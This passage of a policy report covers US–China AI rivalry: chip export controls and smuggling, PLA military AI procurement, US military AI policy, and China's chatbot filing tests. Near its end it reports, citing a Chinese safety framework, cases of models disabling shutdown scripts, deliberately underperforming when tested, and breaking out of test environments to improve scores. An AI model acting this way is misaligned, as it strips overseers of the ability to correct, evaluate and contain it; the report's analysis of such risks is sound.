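- shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers;
- an independent American laboratory has checked samples from each shipment;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The laboratory check also helps the government collect money. The US Constitution bans taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the US for testing, so they can be taxed as imports. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25% import duty that Trump imposed on chips of this kind on 14 January.

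Under the rule, a Chinese company can apply to have H200s shipped to Shanghai with some hope of approval, but BIS would by default refuse the same company H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. Global Times reports that BIS guidance in May 2026 again required licences for advanced chips going to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies are.

### How chips still reach Chinese developers

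Licensed sales depend on both governments. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, claimed that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing has a reason to do so, since every H200 a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for Huawei.

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country. The controls mostly apply to shipping chips, so a company in Singapore or Malaysia can often own Nvidia chips legally and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how common this is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. That range is too wide to establish whether renting is a minor supplement or China's main source of advanced computing.

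The evidence for chip smuggling into China is indirect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Some of the evidence comes from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules on where goods came from.

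Both problems came up on 1 December 2026, when members of two House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for 12 hours. They focused on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and on Huang's relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. Huang insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had not knowingly diverted chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". Huang also told Congress that Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*. Public records do not establish illegal diversion to China, according to EconoTimes'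 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026).

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, raised smuggling and remote access together (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Better enforcement could reduce smuggling, but Congress or BIS would have to change the rules to stop remote rentals that are currently legal.

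Congress is considering three bills that would tighten the controls. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips, which should make smuggling harder. The Match Act is meant to get allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking machines. None of the three bills deals mainly with rented computing power.

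In July 2026, senators prepared to add the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) confirms that the AI Overwatch Act was included. Scott first backed the chip measures on the day of the Huang hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 8 December, the House's defence bill contained all three acts, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

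### Who has more computing power and money

The US has far more computing power than China on every independent estimate. The table uses figures that Epoch AI published in 2026.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power installed since 2022 | About 10% | 72% |
| Share of the world's AI computing power owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% (all Chinese companies) | 71% (five American companies) |
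| Expected 2026 output of the leading chip designer, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) |
| A leading data centre, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 (Huawei, Horinger) | About 1.2 million (SpaceX, Colossus 2) |

The shares in the top two rows differ partly because one depends on where chips are and the other on who owns them. Nvidia sells worldwide, so the third row compares two suppliers rather than the chips each country will install.

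Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's total computing power. If the rest of Epoch AI's estimate is right, its range for smuggled chips puts China's total at between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's count of about 2.7 million is within that range, though it includes some rented Western computing. A ChinaTalk colleague reached 2.8 million by estimating how much computing Chinese companies needed, but called parts of the method guesswork. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

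The estimate for Huawei's output is less uncertain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the extremes of its error ranges. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, and each one is much weaker. The gap per dollar is smaller. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's best chip, but the two may offer about the same memory speed per dollar, which matters more for some work.

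American companies also spend far more. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and exclude Chinese state spending, for which there is no reliable total. Revenue helps explain the gap. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

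### MiniMax M4: designing a model around the shortage

The Shanghai company MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026 and explained how a lack of chips had shaped it. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. It can take in a million tokens at once. MiniMax says the main constraint was memory, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in China.

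A language model needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to keep track of a conversation. For every token it has read, it stores numbers in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again each time it writes a new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and for a million tokens it can take up more HBM than the model's developers can spare.

MiniMax's engineers cut the cache per token to a quarter of its size in their previous model and moved most of it from HBM to solid-state drives, the ordinary storage used in laptops. These drives are cheap and plentiful but slow. To avoid waiting for them, M4 uses sparse attention, which processes only the parts of the earlier text that seem relevant. It predicts which parts it will need next and loads them while still working on the previous step. M4 runs on Huawei's 950DT as well as on chips from Alibaba's T-Head.

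MiniMax says its M4 model can produce three times as much text on Huawei's 950DT chip as Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, can on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's computing power. The models differ as well as the chips, and M4's design might increase output just as much on the GB300. The result is therefore better evidence about the model than about Huawei's hardware.

The redesign reduced the effect of the chip shortage enough for M4 to rank joint first among open models on one widely used index, though 11 closed models scored higher (有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*). The reviewer also found M4 slow, and said it often took ten minutes or more to make a web page. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, Chi and Xu report.

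### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Nvidia and other critics of the controls argue that the restrictions push Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to catch up. Supporters argue that the controls preserve America's lead by keeping China short of computing power. Both could be right, because China can make a larger share of the chips it uses while having fewer chips overall than it would with imports.

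There is good evidence that Chinese developers are switching to Chinese chips. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips, and that the delivery company Meituan trained one on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. DeepSeek has published software for running models on Huawei's hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the same shift, first in running models and then in training them. US export controls probably sped up the switch by making Nvidia's chips harder to get, but they did not create China's ambition to rely on its own chips. The Big Fund is eight years older than the 2022 controls, and Beijing has discouraged purchases even of chips that Washington was willing to sell.

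The evidence on production favours the supporters. SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects it to remain limited to chips with about half the transistor density of Nvidia's until at least 2030. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently an even tighter limit. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 used Korean memory and Taiwanese-made processors, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

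The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold increase from Huawei's 2026 level would be almost four times Nvidia's output this year. The think tank is more convincing when it warns that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so three million would roughly double China's current stock of computing power.

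Export controls on finished chips give Huawei customers, while controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can sell them. The critics' argument is strongest against the controls on finished chips, but it doesn't show that selling China more Nvidia chips would slow Huawei down, because Beijing can reserve state-funded data centres for Chinese suppliers anyway.

The memory shortage should ease as Chinese factories expand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, though, the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter more. Huawei hopes to improve it by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030, and Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips in 2028.

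## Military aims in both countries

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is among the customers for the chips and AI models that China is trying to make domestically. The US military also wants the best models and buys them from private companies, which has led to a public dispute over who decides how the military may use them.

### What "intelligentised" warfare means

Chinese military texts divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern machinery, "informatisation" connects its forces through networks and sensors, and "intelligentisation" (智能化) applies AI to the data. The Pentagon's newest assessment, the *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), says that China expects the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, but that the PLA is still working out the theory and doctrine. The report came out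 in December 2025 and covers 2024.

The PLA's core idea for using AI in battle is "multi-domain precision warfare", which its writers began to discuss in 2021. Commanders would pool data from satellites, ships, aircraft and other sources, use AI to find weak points in how an opponent's forces work together, and then strike those points. For example, if several missile batteries depend on one radar, destroying the radar may disable them all.

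China has published three target dates for military modernisation. It aims to speed up mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation together by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, to basically complete modernisation by 2035, and to make the PLA a "world-class" force by 2049. The current Five-Year Plan keeps to this schedule. The translation *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* includes a part on achieving the centenary goal "on schedule", and the defence publisher Janes reports that the plan makes the shift to intelligentised warfare a military priority.

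China's public descriptions of its 2027 goal are vague, and Americans often describe it as a deadline for taking Taiwan. In its report's summary, the Pentagon states flatly that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but the main text says only that the PLA "probably" measures one of its goals against such a war. ICAS's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, which discusses the version of the plan published in October 2025, argues that China's planners reject timelines for Taiwan. The two readings are compatible, since China could aim to be able to fight by 2027 without setting a date for war.

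### What the PLA wants AI to do

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's own requests for proposals. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. They found the documents with keyword searches and language models, then read a large subset themselves.

Some requests were for software to help commanders make decisions. The PLA wanted tools that would scan news, social media and business data to predict social unrest or political tension, and others that would help officers plan a response. Many armed forces are buying such tools, but the PLA also hopes they will compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

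The requests for targeting systems mostly concerned finding, locating and tracking targets, the steps before choosing and firing a weapon. Many were for help detecting ships and submarines, and the US has a large advantage in submarines. One request for uncrewed systems described software to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances over 200 miles.

The PLA also wants AI for information operations. One of its requests was for a deepfake system that would let operators put one person's face on another's body, with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which shows that the PLA wants AI for use inside China as well as in foreign wars.

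A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product, not that anyone delivered it. Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. Other researchers cannot easily check the quotations, because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually due to their sensitivity.

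### How a civilian company becomes a military supplier

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology and resources between the civilian and military sectors. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced it in 2007. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of the commission that runs it. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but the policy continues. The new Five-Year Plan has a section on it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, that section covers for the first time how the armed forces submit their requirements.

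Procurement records show that the PLA publishes requests, companies and universities bid, and the winner gets a contract that is usually small. This is more ordinary than the term "military-civil fusion" often suggests in American politics, where it can imply that Chinese companies simply hand over whatever the PLA wants. A supplier that does well may later be invited to bid for unadvertised PLA work, where profit margins can be higher than in the civilian market. Registered suppliers can also get government subsidies. Researchers can connect with the military through state laboratories, funding programmes, conferences and industrial parks where military and civilian specialists meet.

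The drone maker Sichuan Tengden was one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapons system. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. The company sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

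McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied who wins these contracts. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. They used language models to extract the details and checked a sample by hand. They then looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies where they could.

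| Type of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| "Nontraditional vendors" | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Nontraditional vendors are companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned. They made up 72% of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. However, state-owned companies received 63% of the disclosed money. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. So military-civil fusion seems to have brought in many new suppliers without displacing the old ones.

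"Nontraditional" vendors are not always independent, either. The most successful, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. When iFlytek sold its shares, the ultimate beneficiaries included its own executives. McFaul and colleagues expect that many other vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state.

The study also found contracts going to universities that foreign partners might consider purely civilian. East China Normal University, which an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence links rates as low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help uncrewed vehicles navigate.

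The PLA can use open-weight models without a contract because its engineers can download them. They may also be learning from closed American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence work. Export controls on chips do little to stop this.

### The June 2026 memorandum

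President Trump set out his policy on military AI on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden memorandum from October 2024 and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security work. Trump ordered them to:

- change their procurement rules within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies;
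- update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and review it every year;
- plan secure data centres and a range for testing AI;
- make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval.

If a company repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

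Trump's memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law and the Constitution. It also rules out using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The memorandum creates no legal rights, so nobody can sue the government for breaking it, though people can still sue under other laws. Its enforcement depends on the chain of command, which ends with the president.

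The directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, may matter more in practice. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is weaker than requiring a person to approve each strike, so small changes to the wording could make a large difference. Some of the new guidance is in a classified annex, so it is harder for outsiders to tell what has changed.

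Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden on who is responsible for AI, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the memorandum. The larger change is in testing and safeguards. Biden gave more of that work to civilian bodies and international agreements, while Trump has moved it into military contracts and security agencies.

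### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The rule against companies disabling AI systems probably came out of a dispute earlier in 2026. The Pentagon wanted its contract with Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of the company's models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and told its staff to phase out Anthropic's products. A federal court issued an injunction against the designation.

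The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about control. Armed forces cannot easily plan an operation around software whose supplier may object halfway through, and voters didn't elect Anthropic to decide what the military may do. Part of Anthropic's argument was that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a lawful use can still be unsafe. Surveillance law may also not yet account for what AI can do with data that the government already holds or can buy.

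The designation is much harder to defend than the Pentagon's wish for fewer restrictions. Fudan University notes that the legal tools behind it were designed mainly for foreign or hostile threats. When a supplier rejects a buyer's terms, the buyer ordinarily uses another supplier, and the Pentagon had others. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for use on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

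The government also found Anthropic hard to replace. On 12 June the Commerce Department put the company's two newest models under export controls, reportedly because Chinese or Russian military users might obtain them. Anthropic disabled access to both models worldwide while it discussed how to restore access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of America's electronic spying, kept using Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model that is good at finding software flaws.

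### Where military aims meet the safety debate

The US military has its own reasons to want safe AI, at least in the sense of AI that works and follows instructions. The June memorandum requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and agencies to prioritize research on these qualities. The White House defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct. Many AI safety researchers work on the same problems, so military funding could help them.

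Military and public safety requirements can still conflict. A model that reliably breaks into foreign networks would meet the NSA's needs but would be very dangerous if criminals obtained it. The military requirements also don't cover models the government doesn't use. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it has already supplied, the rule against unapproved changes could delay the fix.

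The evidence on China is thinner. Among the contracts that McFaul and colleagues found, Beijing Jiaotong University won one to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error, and to build an environment for verifying it. Tsinghua University won another for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which could help test whether their targeting systems are easy to fool. Some people in the PLA evidently worry about reliability, but a few contract titles don't show how much testing the PLA requires before it uses a system.

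China's leaders also have a political reason to keep people in control. The Party places a political commissar alongside each military commander to secure its authority over the armed forces, and it is unlikely to want software making decisions that it doesn't trust its own officers to make alone. But if an army buys AI to make up for weak officers, those officers may not be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

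American security agencies already use civilian AI models and are starting to test them too. Trump told the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security. He also ordered security agencies to offer willing companies joint exercises in attacking their models, and help against "malicious distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers without permission. The NSA has expertise and secret knowledge of threats that a civilian tester may lack. But it also uses models to find software flaws for its own operations, so it may have a conflict of interest when a company wants to limit that ability. Public sources don't show whether Chinese security agencies test civilian models similarly.

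Analysts in both countries also worry that military AI could make a crisis worse. Fudan University warns that faster analysis could lead a government to mistake a local incident for a strategic move, and that governments have few channels for reporting accidents with military AI. Probasco and colleagues recommend US–China talks on software that supports military decisions, though they think binding commitments are unlikely.

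### Why nobody can say whose military AI is better

According to the US Department of Defense, the AI features that Chinese companies advertised at the country's main air show in 2024 were either aspirations or modest tools for narrow tasks. Many of the uncrewed systems on sale still needed people to pilot them remotely or program fixed targets in advance. Chinese state media dismissed the assessment as outdated (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2025, *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*). That criticism has some merit on AI, because most of the evidence dates from before DeepSeek released R1.

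Spending figures don't show who is ahead in military AI. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a consultancy's estimate that China now spends more than the US on military equipment. The estimate covers all equipment and doesn't measure how well any AI in it works. In the procurement study, the contracts for which the PLA disclosed a value were worth $535.5 million, or roughly 0.1% of China's announced defence budget for those two years. Classified purchases could be many times larger. The Pentagon's eight agreements for classified networks show which companies it has signed up, but not what difference their models make in combat.

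A badly run force may also waste good technology. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) assesses the PLA partly through interviews with military personnel and officials from the US, Taiwan and four other countries. It concludes that the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", or quickly finding and striking unplanned targets, which is one of the tasks Chinese planners most want AI to help with. The interviewees came from countries that see China as a rival or a threat, but they had dealt with the PLA directly.

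Chinese leaders may not know how good their forces are either. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and Jones and colleagues say its corruption has led to falsified training certificates and performance reports.

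## The safety and content rules China imposes on its own developers

Most chatbots need government approval before a company can offer them to the public in mainland China. The main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The text requires only a security assessment and a "filing", but regulators have turned the filing into a test that a chatbot must pass before launch.

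### From finished model to public launch

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou takes an open-weight model, trains it further on travel guides and wants to launch it as a chatbot for tourists. It has to file if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators apply that phrase to nearly every chatbot that the public can use, so it would probably cover this one. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the phrase might even cover some products meant for businesses.

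The start-up would not have to file if only its own staff used the chatbot, because the Interim Measures cover services offered to the mainland public. For the same reason, a company can train an extremely capable model and use it internally without filing.

There is also a lighter procedure, called registration, for apps that pass users' questions to a model that has already been through filing. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, explains that a company that changes a model's weights will usually need the full filing instead. According to Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide to the process, the start-up would then go through five steps:

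1. It gets the forms from the provincial cyberspace office.
2. It tests the model and writes a safety assessment. It also prepares a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the office test accounts, some with its extra content controls switched on and some without them.
4. The office checks the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the start-up makes changes and submits again.
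5. The national CAC carries out its own review, then issues a filing number or makes the start-up file again.

The accounts without extra controls let inspectors see how the model itself answers. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how much testing the provincial offices do, and some said the CAC had outsourced it. All the sources expected the inspectors to focus on content.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a time limit. Sabio, whose company sells help with filings, says a full filing can take several months, especially if the model needs repeated testing. The government doesn't publish failed applications, so nobody outside it can calculate an approval rate. The government is handling many more filings than before. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 238 new filings in 2024. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*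 (2026), a CAC notice, records 133 in September and October 2026. By the end of October, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps or features.

Foreign companies go through the same process. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for AI that runs on phones from seven brands, including Apple and Samsung. An industry source told Beijing News that a completed filing did not mean the features were available yet (*七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应*, 2026).

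Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argued that officials had created something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, at least for full filings, because a company gets its number only after two levels of government have reviewed the model.

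After launch, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company has to stop it, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. If users break the law with the chatbot, the company must act against them, for example by suspending their accounts, and report them too. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Sabio reports that in 2026 the CAC made missing filings and registrations a target of a national enforcement campaign.

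### What the test covers

The tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) that took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft it. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix "for reference". But the drafters meant it to support filings, and Sabio calls it the current technical baseline, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number.

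A developer writes its own test questions and updates them at least once a month. The standard sets minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Does it refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
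| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw answers. Companies must also screen what users type using tools such as keyword lists, so users should see fewer bad answers than the test allows. The third test stops developers from passing with a model that refuses anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to discuss them without breaking the content rules.

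The standard lists 31 risks that the 2,000 questions must cover, with at least 50 questions on some and 20 on others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer decides how to divide the rest. Sorting the risks by type gives a fairer idea of the test than its reputation does:

| Type | Risks in the standard | Number of risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Subverting state power; harming national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to social stability | 3 | 150 |
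| Political or ordinary, depending on the case | False and harmful information; other illegal content | 2 | 100 |
| Ordinary harms | Discrimination, violence and pornography, ethnic hatred, promotion of terrorism, privacy, copyright, defamation, unreliable answers and others | 26 | 880 |
| Dangerous capabilities | None named | 0 | 0 |

Some of this sorting is debatable because Chinese officials use "terrorism" and "extremism" more broadly than most governments do, which makes part of the third row political as well. The rules also give political risks more weight than their number suggests. A company's list of blocked keywords must contain at least 200 for each risk in the category that includes subversion and separatism and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but there is no minimum for privacy or copyright.

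Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged that an earlier draft mainly targeted content the Party finds objectionable (*Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*). By a count of risks, that is an overstatement, since discrimination alone accounts for nine of the 31. But it may be right about what worries companies most, because a chatbot that insults the Party will get its developer into more trouble than one that gives bad medical advice.

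The omission of dangerous capabilities from the rules matters more for the American debate. A question about making nerve gas could count under terrorism or danger to people's health, and a careful developer would probably include a few. But a company could write all 2,000 questions without asking about cyberattacks or biological weapons, or checking whether the model might escape human control.

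The method is also unsuited to these dangers because it tests a model's answers rather than its abilities. To measure hacking ability, testers would give the model tools and a computer system to break into, preferably after removing its tendency to refuse. The standard does make companies look for hidden backdoors and software flaws, but this protects the model from attackers without preventing the model from being used to harm others. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable when testing for biased or unreliable answers, but it is much too low for instructions on making a pathogen, because one good answer could be enough.

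The 2025 standard builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The 2024 document included a passage telling developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It had no tests for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

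### Newer rules and how binding they are

Since September 2025, the labelling rules have legally required companies to mark AI-generated content in a way that people can see or hear, and to put hidden information in the file that identifies where it came from. The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, as the absence of a "T" in its number indicates. An AI-made video needs a notice in its opening frames and a record in its metadata, and both should remain when someone downloads it. Labelling may help against deepfakes and fraud, but it does not address a model's ability to attack a computer system.

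China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article provides a legal basis for future safety rules but doesn't require developers to carry out any specific test. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan. The Interim Measures rely partly on this law for their penalties, so the increase could affect chatbot companies too.

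Ethics reviews can start earlier than filing because they apply to research as well as to public services. Under trial rules from 2023, organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee. A few kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, also need a second review by outside experts. According to Xinhua, a vice minister said in August 2026 that the government was organising several cities to carry out AI ethics reviews. An ethics review could in principle stop a dangerous project before training begins. However, a committee inside the organisation that wants to do the research makes the first decision, and the rules don't define an unacceptable level of hacking or biological ability.

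In May 2026, the CAC and two other bodies issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes this as the first time China had treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. According to Forkast, users must keep the final say over what an agent does, and the CAC gave "loss of behavioral control" as one of its reasons for acting. Like the State Council's AI Plus opinions, the document sets goals for officials but no penalties for developers, so Forkast overstates its force by calling it a regulation.

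The most direct official treatment of catastrophic risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The first version warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 revision listed risks in more detail and included principles for grading them by severity (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in the revision about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Party's usual focus on information content.

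TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific. It describes cases reported by the industry in which a model:

- refused to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script;
- realised that it was being tested and deliberately did worse;
- broke out of its test environment and into real computer systems to improve its score.

TC260 also warns that agents could launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can control. American AI safety researchers would recognise all of these concerns, but they might not expect the same document to list foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so it is natural for one list to cover both restrictions on chip exports and AI systems that don't follow instructions.

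The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is not binding, but regulators could use it as a yardstick when dealing with companies, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). That is plausible because the CAC supervised the drafting (新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)) and also decides whether a company gets a filing number. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's technical strength to keep its influence over AI policy. A sensible company would read the framework as a hint about future rules, though it could put off acting on it more easily than it could put off a test with a pass mark.

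### What Chinese developers publish about dangerous capabilities

The safety assessments in the filings are confidential, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety and be more open about the results. They have published much less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American companies have.

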